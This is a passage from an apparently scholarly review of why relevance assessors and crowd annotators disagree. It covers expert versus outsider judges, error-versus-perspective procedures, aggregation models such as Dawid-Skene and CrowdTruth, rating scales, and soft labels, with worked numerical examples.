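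There may have been no decisive evidence, because people had different standards or understood the request differently. Alternatively, something in the document may have misled people without making them doubt themselves. The same thesis contains support for this second explanation. In another experiment, participants thought aloud, and some of their judgments turned out to rest on a wrong perception, for instance because they didn't know the subject, misunderstood the topic or didn't find a keyword they expected. These wrong perceptions sometimes still led to the correct label.

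Confident disagreement is weak evidence of a genuine difference of view. Asking annotators how certain they are can help find doubtful labels on easy documents, but it will miss many disputes in which both sides feel sure. To distinguish a difference of view from unnoticed error in those disputes, someone could show each side the passage the other relied on and ask whether it changes their judgement.

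### Experts and outsiders

In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three classes of judge. "Gold" judges were experts in the search task and had written the topics, "silver" judges were experts but had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges were not experts and had not written them. Agreement between the groups was low. Switching groups changed system scores and rankings slightly but consistently, and the researchers concluded that bronze judges might not be able to replace the others.

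Outsiders may disagree with experts because they lack facts or know too little about the searcher, as in the red wine example. The disagreement reflects perspective only if the two groups would still demand different evidence once they knew the same things.

The search task in this comparison came from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the organisers suspected that the outsiders lacked information. The next year's topics came from emails the public had sent to the agency (Balog, Thomas and colleagues, 2008, *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track*). Outside judges received each email, the agency's reply and any pages on its website linked in the reply. If such material makes outsiders judge like insiders, the gap was mostly due to ambiguity. But nobody from the agency was available to judge documents that year, so the organisers couldn't test this.

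People who write topics also make mistakes. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote the topics for a web collection and judged its 10,333 topic-page pairs. Two outsiders also judged each pair. When Sakai, Tao and colleagues reconsidered pages that they had rejected but outsiders had accepted, they decided that almost half were relevant. They knew why they were looking at these pages again, so some of the reversals may be deference to the outsiders. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that the outsider is wrong whenever the two labels differ.

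Researchers could check whether dissent is related to expertise by recording how much each assessor knows about the topic. Ruthven, Baillie and Elsweiler (2007), in *The relative effects of knowledge, interest and confidence in assessing relevance*, gave TREC assessors a questionnaire on their knowledge of a topic, interest in it and confidence in judging it. If the dissenters on a technical page are mostly those who know least about the subject, a missing fact becomes a more likely cause of the disagreement.

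### Strictness, novelty and trust

How strictly a person judges relevance can look like a personal trait. In *Measuring User Relevance Criteria*, Scholer, Turpin and Wu (2008) discuss finding an individual user's relevance threshold with methods from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Researchers could then pair users with judges who have similar thresholds. A threshold indicates how much relevance a person requires, but it doesn't explain why they require that much.

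Thresholds can also shift with how a task is arranged. Sakai and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Falk Scholer, Diane Kelly and others in which the relevance of the first 20 documents affected how people graded the next 28. In a trial with 370 pages, Kutlu and colleagues found that the crowd's majority label matched NIST's on 67 percent of pages when workers switched between topics, and on 78 percent when they finished one topic before starting another. They had seen some workers overrate pages while switching, and suggested that those workers could not settle on a threshold.

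Strictness is not a reliable mark of expertise. In the web collection that Sakai and colleagues built, outsiders were more lenient than the topic writers. But when Sormunen's assessors re-judged older TREC topics, they were stricter than the topic writers, who had accepted many documents that his assessors considered only marginal. An assessor with a reasoned standard should apply it regardless of the order of the documents. If her threshold depends on the last 20 documents she saw, her labels partly reflect that order.

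People also judge documents by criteria other than topic and amount of content. Kutlu and colleagues cite earlier research on two of these, novelty and the reliability of the source. Two assessors who disagree about whether a page adds anything new may be imagining searchers who have read different things, in which case a line about what the searcher has read would settle it. Disputes about trust are more likely to continue. An assessor who distrusts a website because she has confused it with another has made an error, but one who knows what the site is and thinks a health claim needs a better source is applying a reasoned standard.

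Instructions can turn some of these preferences into rules. In the 2008 task described by Balog and colleagues, judges were looking for "key pages" and could give a page the lowest grade because it was out of date, too informal or written for too narrow an audience. An assessor who ignored a page's age would have departed from the instructions, but in a task without that rule the same judgement might have been defensible. Assessors could still legitimately disagree about how informal was too informal, because the rule didn't define it.

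### Asking people to check their reasons

The clearest procedure for separating errors from defensible differences is the two-round one in *VariErr NLI*. The task is natural language inference, in which annotators read a premise and decide whether it makes a second sentence true, false or neither.

1. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs chosen from a set known for disagreement. They could give more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 explanations.
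2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names, including their own. For each one, they decided whether it made sense for its label.

A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it. An error is therefore roughly a judgment that its maker would withdraw, regardless of what the majority chose. Annotators stood by 89 percent of their explanations. Of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 pairs, 129 counted as errors, which left 749, an average of 1.5 per pair.

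In one pair, the premise says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second sentence says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "false" because the premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two others answered "neither" because the premise gives no upper limit. In the second round, the first annotator rejected his or her own explanation, so "false" was counted as an error, although two of the other three annotators thought the explanation made sense. The first annotator had probably noticed a mistake. But the second round also showed everyone the competing explanations, so it's unclear whether annotators who rejected their own explanations corrected themselves or were persuaded by others.

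Colleagues' opinions were a poor substitute for asking the person who gave the label. Of the 100 labels with the least support from colleagues, only 47 were errors by the dataset's definition. Removing labels that annotators had themselves withdrawn raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only explanations that most colleagues accepted raised it to 0.69, but that filter selects for agreement by design and would remove many minority views that annotators still held.

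The number of errors counted also depends on how readily people admit them. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that annotators differed greatly in how often they rejected their own explanations. In their model, a typical annotator rejects about 7 percent, while annotators one standard deviation below and above typical reject about 2 and 21 percent. With only four annotators, these are rough estimates, but they show that a label may be kept because the annotator is reluctant to admit a mistake. The odds of annotators rejecting their own explanations were also about a third lower on ambiguous items.

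Not all labels that survive reflect different perspectives, because an ambiguous sentence can support two labels even when annotators apply the same standards. The second-round answers could help separate these cases. If two annotators accept each other's explanations, the sentence probably allows both readings. If each stands by their own explanation and rejects the other's, they are more likely to have a real difference of view, though one may still be mistaken.

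### Adapting the procedure to relevance

*VariErr NLI* tested the procedure only on English sentence pairs, though its authors expect it to work for other tasks. In relevance judgements, whether a reason is good also depends on what the searcher needs. "It gives no dosage" is a good reason to reject a page if the searcher is a nurse about to give a drug, but not if the searcher is writing a history of the drug. Assessors would therefore need a fixed description of the searcher before the first round, and a chance to change their labels if the reasons showed that the description was unclear.

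Documents are also longer than sentence pairs, so an annotator can more easily miss that a reason is false. For example, "it gives no dosage" may sound convincing even though the dosage is on page six. In the second round, annotators would therefore have to check whether each reason is true of the document as well as whether it supports the label. Assessors should also reconsider their own labels before they see anyone else's reasons, and again afterwards. A change before they see the reasons suggests a slip or an unsettled view. A change afterwards could be a correction or deference, so researchers should ask what prompted it.

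The four annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes of combined work per sentence pair. At that rate, the 86,000 documents in the TREC-8 pool would take more than 28,000 hours, compared with the roughly 700 that assessors actually spent, and longer texts would take more. Using the procedure on a sample of disputed documents would be more practical. The sample should include some documents on which everyone agreed, because Kutlu and colleagues found that people can reach the same label for bad reasons.

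## How do statistical methods divide disagreement between assessors and documents?

Researchers who pay several crowd workers to judge each document have to combine the labels into one answer key. Some statistical methods do this by estimating how reliable each worker is, and a few also estimate how clear each document is. These estimates are used to attribute disagreement to the workers or the documents. But researchers can't tell from labels alone why people disagree, so every method relies on assumptions, which affect how it treats a reasonable minority view.

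### Majority vote and error tables

If three assessors are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. But majority vote gives every assessor the same weight, so two who are guessing can outvote one who reads carefully.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their problem involved several doctors who had recorded the same patients' histories.

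Applied to relevance, the Dawid-Skene model assumes that every document has one true label, which nobody observes. Each assessor has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. With two labels, the table is determined by how often the assessor accepts relevant documents and how often they accept irrelevant ones.

Anyone who knew the true labels could fill in the tables by counting, and anyone who knew the tables could work out the probable true labels. Since both are unknown, the method alternates between them:

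1. Take each document's majority label as its provisional true label.
2. Compare every assessor's labels with the provisional ones to estimate the error tables and the share of documents that are relevant.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each document is relevant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each document in proportion to its probability, until the figures stop changing.

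Dawid and Skene describe this procedure, known as expectation-maximisation or EM, as "slow but sure". The formula for step 3 is

P(k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Here π(k) is the share of documents whose true label is k, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the probability that assessor 1 gives the label y₁ to such a document. The sign ∝ means the results for the different labels still need to be scaled to add up to 1.

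Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example where the model overturns a majority. In the equivalent example for relevance, 20 percent of documents are relevant, and three assessors judge one document.

| Assessor | Accepts relevant documents | Accepts irrelevant documents | Label for this document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Relevant |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Relevant |
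| 3 | 90% | 20% | Not relevant |

If the document is relevant, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. If it is irrelevant, the product is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that it is relevant is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11 percent, although two of the three assessors accepted it. The probability is this low partly because only 20 percent of documents are relevant. If half were relevant, it would be 34 percent, still too low to support the majority's judgment.

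The error tables also handle some kinds of bad assessor well. An assessor who accepts 90 percent of documents whatever their true label has no effect on the result, because the same number multiplies both products. A lenient assessor is still useful, since a rejection from someone who rarely rejects is strong evidence. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that an assessor who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, though the model fails if too many assessors are like that.

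### Testing the methods on two TREC collections

*Mix and Match* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) compared majority vote with Dawid-Skene for combining crowd labels on two TREC collections, using NIST's labels as the standard. The table shows how the combined labels compared with NIST's, as a percentage of documents.

| | Million Query 2009, majority vote | Million Query 2009, Dawid-Skene | Web track 2014, majority vote | Web track 2014, Dawid-Skene |
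|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label as NIST | 65 | 70 | 80 | 81 |
| Crowd accepted, NIST rejected | 25 | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| Crowd rejected, NIST accepted | 10 | 13 | 6 | 8 |

Dawid-Skene helped more on the 2009 collection, where the workers varied more in reliability. Weighting workers makes little difference when they are about equally reliable. On both collections the model removed some false acceptances and added fewer false rejections, which suggests it was mostly correcting for lenient workers.

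A one-point gain on the Web track is too small to show which method is better, because NIST's labels are uncertain. When Kutlu and colleagues re-examined 200 disputed pages from that collection in *Crowd vs. Expert*, they agreed with NIST on only about half. A method that recovered the correct label for such a page could lose accuracy when scored against NIST's labels.

Accuracy also varied less between methods than between topics. Under Dawid-Skene, its standard deviation across topics was 11 points on the 2009 collection and 15 on the Web track. The basic Dawid-Skene model has no term for a confusing topic or document, so it attributes all disagreement to the assessors' error rates.

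Kutlu and colleagues tested how much it would help to know which topics cause disagreement. They assumed someone could identify the topics with the most disagreement in advance and send those to NIST's assessors first, leaving the rest to the crowd. On the Web track, NIST would then have to judge only 15 to 20 percent of the documents for the ranking of search systems to reach a tau of 0.9 with the ranking from NIST's full labels. On the 2009 collection, it would have to judge 55 percent. These figures are a best case, because nobody yet had a way to identify those topics in advance.

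### A minority view becomes an error

Suppose ten assessors judge 100 pages about jaguars. All ten accept the same 40 pages and reject another 40. The last 20 answer the question but cite no sources. Six assessors accept them, and the other four reject them for lack of a source.

If Dawid-Skene starts from the majority vote, step 1 labels the 20 unsourced pages relevant. Step 2 then gives the six assessors perfect error tables and estimates that the other four reject a third of all relevant pages (20 out of 60). In step 3, an unsourced page could be irrelevant only if all six assessors had wrongly accepted it, which has zero probability under their error tables. The algorithm therefore stops with a probability of 1 that each of the 20 pages is relevant, although 40 percent of the assessors rejected them.

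The result would be the same whether the four had good reasons or had all misunderstood the instructions. With one true label per document, anyone who disagrees with it is in error by definition, so estimating the error rates more precisely doesn't help to tell these cases apart.

The model also multiplies the assessors' probabilities together, which is correct only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose relevant and irrelevant documents are equally common, and three assessors who are each right 80 percent of the time accept a document. The model gives it a 98 percent chance of being relevant. But if the three always make the same mistakes, their agreement provides no more evidence than one label, and the right figure is 80 percent. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection in which annotators missed the same hard-to-spot names. A high probability from Dawid-Skene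 therefore doesn't rule out a mistake that the assessors share.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, used simulations to measure how much of a minority's view these methods lose. They simulated 150 annotators, about 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority group, who labeled 500 items with two possible answers. The groups held opposite views on a chosen share of the items. Every annotator sometimes ignored the group's view and answered at random, and each item kept five labels. Majority vote, Dawid-Skene and three related models recovered the majority's answers well, but they did worse on the minority's answers the more often the groups disagreed.

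Some of that loss is unavoidable for any method that gives one label per item. If the groups hold opposite views on 30 percent of items, a method that always finds the majority's answer can match the minority's on only 70 percent.

*NUTMEG* estimates a separate true label for each group on each item. In its model, an annotator either gives their group's true label or "spams", meaning they answer without regard to that label. In simulations, this method recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar older model.

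Recovering a small group's answers takes many labels per item. In a test where the groups differed on 20 percent of items, five labels per item were enough to recover 92 percent of the minority's answers when the minority made up 30 percent of the annotators. When it made up 10 percent, the same accuracy required more than 15 labels per item. With five, about 59 percent of items would have no label from the minority.

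The method also requires each annotator's group to be specified in advance, and it assumes that members of a group agree. Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by age, gender, race and education when they applied it to real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. It helped predict the politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness, and they suspected that views on offensiveness didn't differ by those traits. Opinions on whether a page about jaguars needs a source may not either. Even with the right groups, separate true labels would not prove a difference of perspective, because a group that took "jaguar" to mean the car would also get its own labels.

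### How CrowdTruth scores documents and workers

*CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) allows for unclear documents and labels as well as unreliable workers. It scores workers, documents and possible answers from 0 to 1, and uses each kind of score to weight the others. This is meant to avoid calling a document ambiguous because careless workers judged it, or calling workers careless because they judged an ambiguous document.

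The method first turns every judgment into a vector with one position for each possible answer. For a yes-or-no relevance judgment, "relevant" becomes (1, 0) and "not relevant" becomes (0, 1). It then compares vectors by their cosine, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(v, w) = Σ v(a)w(a)q(a) / √(Σ v(a)²q(a) × Σ w(a)²q(a))

The sums run over the possible answers, and q(a) is the quality score of answer a. When each worker gives only one answer, the cosine between two workers is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

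A document's clarity is the average agreement among all pairs of workers who judged it, with more weight for pairs of good workers:

clarity(d) = Σ cos(i, j) × quality(i) × quality(j) / Σ quality(i) × quality(j)

A worker's quality is the product of two averages:

- Agreement with individuals is the average cosine between this worker and every other worker on the documents both judged. Good workers and clear documents count for more.
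- Agreement with the rest is the average cosine between this worker's vector and the sum of everybody else's vectors for the same document. Clear documents again count for more.

The quality of an answer depends on how likely one worker is to choose it for a document when another worker has. This probability is an average weighted by the workers' quality and the documents' clarity.

Each score depends on the others, so CrowdTruth starts with every score at 1 and recalculates them repeatedly until they barely change. It then gives each document a score for each answer, which is the share of workers who chose that answer, weighted by worker quality.

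### Two workers who dissent

Suppose five workers judge four documents, and workers D and E together disagree with the others about two of them.

| Document | A, B and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant | Relevant |
| 2 | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| 3 | Relevant | Not relevant |
| 4 | Not relevant | Relevant |

On the first pass, all the scores are 1. Worker A agrees with all four colleagues on documents 1 and 2 and with two of the four on documents 3 and 4, so A's agreement with individuals is 12/16 = 0.75. D agrees with all four colleagues on documents 1 and 2 but only with E on the other two, which gives 10/16 = 0.625.

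Everyone's cosine for agreement with the rest is 1 on documents 1 and 2. On document 3, A's four colleagues are split two against two, so A's cosine is 2/√(2² + 2²) = 0.71. D's colleagues are split three to one against D, so D's cosine is 1/√(3² + 1²) = 0.32. Document 4 gives the same figures. Averaged over the four documents, agreement with the rest is 0.85 for A and 0.66 for D.

Multiplying the two averages gives a quality of 0.64 for A, B and C, and 0.41 for D and E. On a disputed document, D and E's share of the vote falls from 40 percent to 30 percent (2 × 0.41 / (2 × 0.41 + 3 × 0.64)).

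Further passes restore some of the weight that workers D and E lost. Only 4 of the 10 pairs of workers agree on documents 3 and 4, so these documents get a clarity of 0.4, and disagreement about them counts less against D and E.

The scores are quite different if D and E dissent just as often but never on the same document. For example, D alone might disagree with the other four workers on documents 1 and 2, and E alone on documents 3 and 4.

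| | Quality of A, B and C | Quality of D and E | Dissenters' share of the vote on a disputed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, first pass | 0.64 | 0.41 | 30% (40% unweighted) |
| Together, final | 0.79 | 0.60 | 34% |
| Separately, first pass | 0.71 | 0.18 | 7% (20% unweighted) |
| Separately, final | 0.85 | 0.22 | 7% |

Dawid-Skene does not make this distinction. Suppose that in both cases the majority accepts one of the two documents D disputes and rejects the other, and the same is true for E. D and E then each appear to be wrong on half of the relevant documents and half of the irrelevant ones. Coin tosses would give the same error table, so the model gives their labels no weight in either case.

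CrowdTruth's distinction is useful because careless people seldom make the same mistakes, so dissent that several workers share is more likely to have a common cause. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest using workers' agreement with each other to find "communities of thought". But as Ivey and colleagues note, CrowdTruth models disagreement without modelling its origins, so the scores don't identify that cause. A lone dissenter with a well-reasoned view also scores as poorly as a worker who produced the same labels by clicking at random.

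### Crowd workers compared with NIST

Inel, Haralabopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Studying Topical Relevance with Evidence-based Crowdsourcing*, applied CrowdTruth to relevance judgments. They first ran eight pilots to find out how best to ask the question. The material was 120 pairs of a topic and a *New York Times* article of up to 1,000 words, and 15 workers judged each pair in each pilot. (The four pilots that split articles into paragraphs used 116 of the pairs.)

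The pilots varied the number of grades, whether workers judged whole articles or individual paragraphs, and whether they had to highlight the words that supported their answer. When workers judged paragraphs, the article received the score of its most relevant paragraph. An article counted as relevant if its score reached a threshold.

The table shows F1 for relevant articles, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of accepted articles that are relevant with the share of relevant articles that are accepted. NIST's labels scored 0.80.

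| What workers judged | F1 without highlighting | F1 with highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article, three grades later merged into two | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Whole article, two grades | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Paragraphs in their original order, two grades | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Paragraphs in random order, two grades | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In Inel and colleagues' best design, workers judged paragraphs in random order and highlighted their evidence. They suggest that people who see paragraphs in order tend to repeat the label they gave the previous one. Highlighting helped in three of the four comparisons. They concluded that a large enough crowd performs at least as well as NIST's assessors, and that five workers were enough to match them on a two-grade scale.

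However, this comparison favours the crowd. The reference labels came from three of the paper's authors, who judged the articles without seeing NIST's labels and then discussed the cases where they strongly disagreed. For each pilot, they chose the threshold that gave the crowd the highest F1 against these reference labels, using the same articles on which they reported the result, but made no such adjustment to NIST's labels. The best thresholds ranged from 0.47 to 0.90.

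NIST was stricter than the three authors, calling 55 of the 120 articles relevant while they called 67 relevant. On a two-grade scale they disagreed about 24 articles, 18 of which NIST rejected and the authors accepted. Much of NIST's lower score could therefore reflect a higher standard for relevance, since only the crowd's threshold could be adjusted to match the authors' standard. A fairer test would set the threshold on some topics and measure F1 on others.

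The instructions also make the crowd's disagreement hard to interpret. Inel and colleagues did not define the grades for workers, because they wanted to leave room for meaningful disagreement. But undefined grades are ambiguous, so workers may have graded an article differently even when they agreed about what the searcher needed.

They then used the best design to judge 23,554 pairs from 250 topics, with seven workers per pair instead of 15 to save money. The run collected 164,878 judgments from 463 workers and cost $4,000. This time the authors set the thresholds by comparison with NIST's labels, which covered about 5,950 of the pairs.

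The crowd and NIST gave the same label to 63 percent of those pairs on a two-grade scale and 54 percent on a three-grade scale. NIST had rejected about 60 percent of the pairs, so a judge who rejected every pair would have agreed with NIST about as often. The comparison is a little unfair to the crowd because the thresholds maximised F1 rather than raw agreement. Still, the result is much weaker than seemed likely from the pilots.

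The ranking of search systems also changed. For nDCG with two grades, tau between the official TREC ranking and the crowd's was 0.63, so about 18 percent of system pairs changed order, compared with about 3 percent in Voorhees's experiment. Some of this difference may come from the documents, because the crowd judged only short articles.

Inel and colleagues inspected the three topics with the most disagreement and found that NIST's assessors had been very restrictive on all three. For the topic "New Hydroelectric Projects", NIST rejected articles that describe projects at Niagara at length, and the researchers couldn't see why. For "Euro opposition", the crowd accepted articles about the European currency even when they didn't discuss opposition to it. The crowd seems to have misread this request or applied a very loose standard, while NIST's hydroelectric labels could be errors or a strict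 reading of "new". Both topics have low agreement, so someone had to read the articles to notice this difference.

### What reviewers objected to

CrowdTruth's thresholds and reference labels had also drawn criticism in a different study. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues tested an earlier version of the metrics on four tasks in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*. In one, workers read a medical sentence and chose from a list the relations it expresses between two terms, such as a drug treating a disease. In another, they marked which words in a news sentence describe events. CrowdTruth had a higher F1 than majority vote on every task, with 0.908 against 0.847 on the medical sentences and 0.956 against 0.544 on the news. The *Semantic Web* journal published the reviews of the paper's successive drafts.

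Gerhard Wohlgenannt, who reviewed Dumitrache and colleagues in 2017, suspected that majority vote would do about as well as CrowdTruth if its threshold were lower, such as accepting any answer that 30 percent of workers chose. For a yes-or-no question, using the earlier version of CrowdTruth is equivalent to changing the vote threshold. If a share x of workers choose "relevant", the document's score is x / √(x² + (1 − x)²), which rises whenever x rises. A threshold of 0.6 on this score accepts every document with at least 43 percent of the votes. Version 2.0 weights the workers, so the equivalence is no longer exact, but the weights may not change the result much if most workers have similar scores.

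Wohlgenannt also pointed out that the best threshold differed greatly between tasks, and that a badly chosen one would do worse than majority vote. The best values ranged from 0.05 for the news to 0.6 for the medical sentences. An anonymous reviewer of Dumitrache and colleagues added that researchers can find the best value only by comparing the results with trusted labels, which they usually don't have. In the final paper, Dumitrache and colleagues recommend low thresholds for open-ended tasks and higher ones for tasks with a fixed list of answers. They admit that the choice is difficult without trusted labels, and say they would ultimately prefer to use the continuous scores without thresholds.

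The same reviewer thought majority vote was too weak a baseline. It tends to return few answers per item, so it misses many when several are correct. The reviewer suggested adding an expectation-maximisation method, the family that includes Dawid-Skene. Dumitrache and colleagues replied in the paper that other aggregation methods handle only fixed lists of answers and don't model ambiguity. They did not add the comparison, so the study doesn't show whether CrowdTruth would outperform Dawid-Skene on tasks that suit both.

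The reviewers' most serious doubt about the paper by Dumitrache and colleagues concerned its reference labels. Where the crowd and the experts disagreed, one of the paper's authors had decided who was right, and one reviewer asked whether the authors were more reliable than the experts. In a later round, an anonymous reviewer asked for a test against the experts' labels alone, which the final paper includes. In that test, CrowdTruth still did better than majority vote on the two open-ended tasks with expert labels, but the two methods did essentially the same on the medical sentences. Dumitrache and colleagues defend their own reference labels by giving examples of the experts' mistakes and omissions. The anonymous reviewer in the last round had no further objections.

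Of these tasks, the medical one is most like judging relevance, because workers choose from a fixed list. The test against expert labels therefore gives little reason to expect CrowdTruth to produce a better yes-or-no answer key than majority vote. CrowdTruth may still help find disputed documents.

Wohlgenannt also asked for evidence that the method's filter for bad workers is effective. The filter removes people whose agreement with the others lies outside one standard deviation for the task. Dumitrache and colleagues say it is meant to catch workers who constantly disagree, not to punish disagreement with the majority. They also checked samples by hand. But a worker who consistently applies a minority standard also constantly disagrees. In the example with five workers, D and E fall outside one standard deviation on both measures of agreement. The filter would remove them before calculating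 any scores, and all four documents would then appear perfectly clear.

### Two grades or a hundred

The amount of disagreement also depends on the rating scale. Inel and colleagues concluded that two grades are more reliable than three. They scored NIST's labels against their own and found an F1 of 0.57 for "highly relevant" and 0.45 for "relevant", but 0.80 after merging the two grades.

Merging grades is bound to remove some disagreement. NIST and the authors disagreed about 42 articles on the three-grade scale, and 18 of them were disagreements between "relevant" and "highly relevant". The pilots with whole articles are a better test, because some workers used two grades and others used three, which the authors later merged into two. Two grades did better without highlighting (0.90 versus 0.85) and three did better with it (0.91 versus 0.85), so neither scale had a clear advantage.

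Roitero, Maddalena and Mizzaro (2021), in *On the effect of relevance scales in crowdsourcing relevance assessments*, compared crowd judgments on scales with two, four and 100 levels, and a fourth set from magnitude estimation, in which people rate relevance with any positive number. All four sets agreed with expert labels to a similar degree, but crowd workers agreed with one another more on the finer scales. Finer scales also gave higher correlations between rankings of search systems.

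This seems to contradict the finding by Parry and colleagues that assessors agree less with four grades than with two. The findings may differ because of how researchers measure agreement. Standard kappa does not account for how far apart two grades are, whereas a measure that does would count scores of 70 and 75 out of 100 as close agreement. On a two-grade scale, the same two assessors would disagree completely if the boundary fell between their opinions.

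A finer scale can also cause problems. On a 100-level scale, an assessor who gives 100 to the first good document has no higher number left for a better one. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) examines this problem. Magnitude estimation avoids it because the numbers have no upper limit, but each assessor then makes up their own scale.

These private scales can show differences that grades miss. Maddalena and Mizzaro (2017), in *On crowdsourcing relevance magnitudes for information retrieval evaluation*, found that the top search systems differed substantially between evaluations using magnitudes and those using ordinary grades, partly because people disagreed about how much a difference in relevance matters. They concluded that a single view of relevance is unlikely to represent a whole population of users.

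Two people can put documents in the same order and still disagree in this way. Suppose one assessor gives three documents the magnitudes 100, 20 and 10, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. A search system swaps the best two. If the magnitudes serve as gains, the system's nDCG is 0.75 by the first assessor's numbers and 0.92 by the second's. Multiplying all of one assessor's numbers by a constant would not change either score. The assessors might really disagree about how much better the best document is, or one of them might just habitually use large ratios. Asking both to rate other things, such as the lengths of lines, would help show which explanation is right, because a habit of using large ratios should appear there too.

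## What do soft labels and models of individual annotators keep?

Researchers can also keep the disagreement between assessors and use it to train or test a system. A soft label records the share of assessors who chose each answer, while a model of individual annotators predicts each person's label. Both keep information that a majority vote discards, but neither records why people disagreed.

### The case against a single truth

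Perspectivists believe that researchers should keep and model differing annotations instead of merging them into one truth. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against seven "myths" about annotation, including the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad and that detailed guidelines help.

Aroyo and Welty's evidence came mostly from asking people which medical relation a sentence expresses. One sentence said that during the Second World War people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus, because antibiotics were in short supply. Some annotators thought it meant that antibiotics treat typhus, and others that they prevent it. Everyone agreed on which relation was expressed by a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement can show which sentences are vague,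 though they accepted that it can also show that an annotator is doing poor work.

They also thought that guidelines could remove disagreement without improving the labels. One set told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital even when the sentence said she had come somewhere else to escape the chaos there.

Basile (2020) makes a different argument in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*. On highly subjective tasks, such as recognising offensive language, Basile considers all annotators correct when they disagree because their opinions differ. For more objective tasks, such as labelling nouns and verbs, Basile attributes most disagreement to mistakes or different interpretations of the rules.

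The typhus sentence is ambiguous, whereas Basile's argument is about perspective. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses the term "human label variation" for both. The term includes ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, genuine disagreement and questions with several correct answers, but excludes errors such as slips of attention. The labels that researchers collect still contain those errors, and Plank calls separating them from the useful variation an open challenge.

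Grouping the causes of disagreement together can hide a conflict between aims. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites some research in which capturing disagreement brought out minority voices and other research in which it exposed unclear tasks. A developer would normally want to fix an unclear task, which removes the disagreement, but would have to preserve the disagreement to represent a minority.

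In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) argue that a majority label can represent very few of the people who contributed to it. In one of their examples, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of them. This is weak support for keeping every opinion, because mistakes alone could produce a similar result. If each radiologist answered a yes-or-no question correctly 89 percent of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Each radiologist would then differ from the majority on about 11 percent of images, almost always because the radiologist was wrong.

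### Keeping every label and testing against every view

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect labels from many people but may still reduce them to one label per item. In the strong form, they keep all the labels when they train or test a model. Basile makes the similar but more specific proposal that researchers should always publish every annotator's labels and test models of highly subjective tasks against them.

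Publishing every label is easy to justify because it doesn't imply that all the labels are sound. Researchers need individual labels to look for careless assessors, rival readings and different standards, and they can't recover those labels from a majority vote. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets on the quality of arguments and found that only 24 included individual labels.

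Testing a system against every view requires the stronger assumption that each label is worth matching. If an assessor rejected a page because she missed the paragraph that answers the query, predicting her rejection helps nobody.

Basile used a simulation to argue for testing against each annotator's labels separately. Ten simulated annotators, in two equal groups, labelled 1,000 items. Basile varied difficulty, the chance that an annotator gave a wrong label, and subjectivity, the chance that the right label for an item depended on the annotator's group. When Basile trained classifiers on majority labels, their accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but this relationship weakened as subjectivity increased. The relationship was much clearer when Basile trained and tested a separate classifier on each annotator's labels and averaged the results.

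Separate testing therefore reduced the interference from differences of opinion. But Basile had set the error rate in advance, and the error rate in real annotators' labels isn't known in advance. A classifier tested on one person's labels also loses points whenever it avoids that person's mistakes.

### Training on a soft label

If six of ten assessors accept a page, its soft label is 0.6 for "relevant" and 0.4 for "not relevant". Developers can train a model on soft labels by minimising cross-entropy:

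L = −Σ p(k) log m(k)

Here p(k) is the share of assessors who chose answer k, and m(k) is the probability the model gives to that answer. With a majority label, p is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the other. The table shows the loss for three predictions, using natural logarithms.

| Model's probability that the page is relevant | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
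| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

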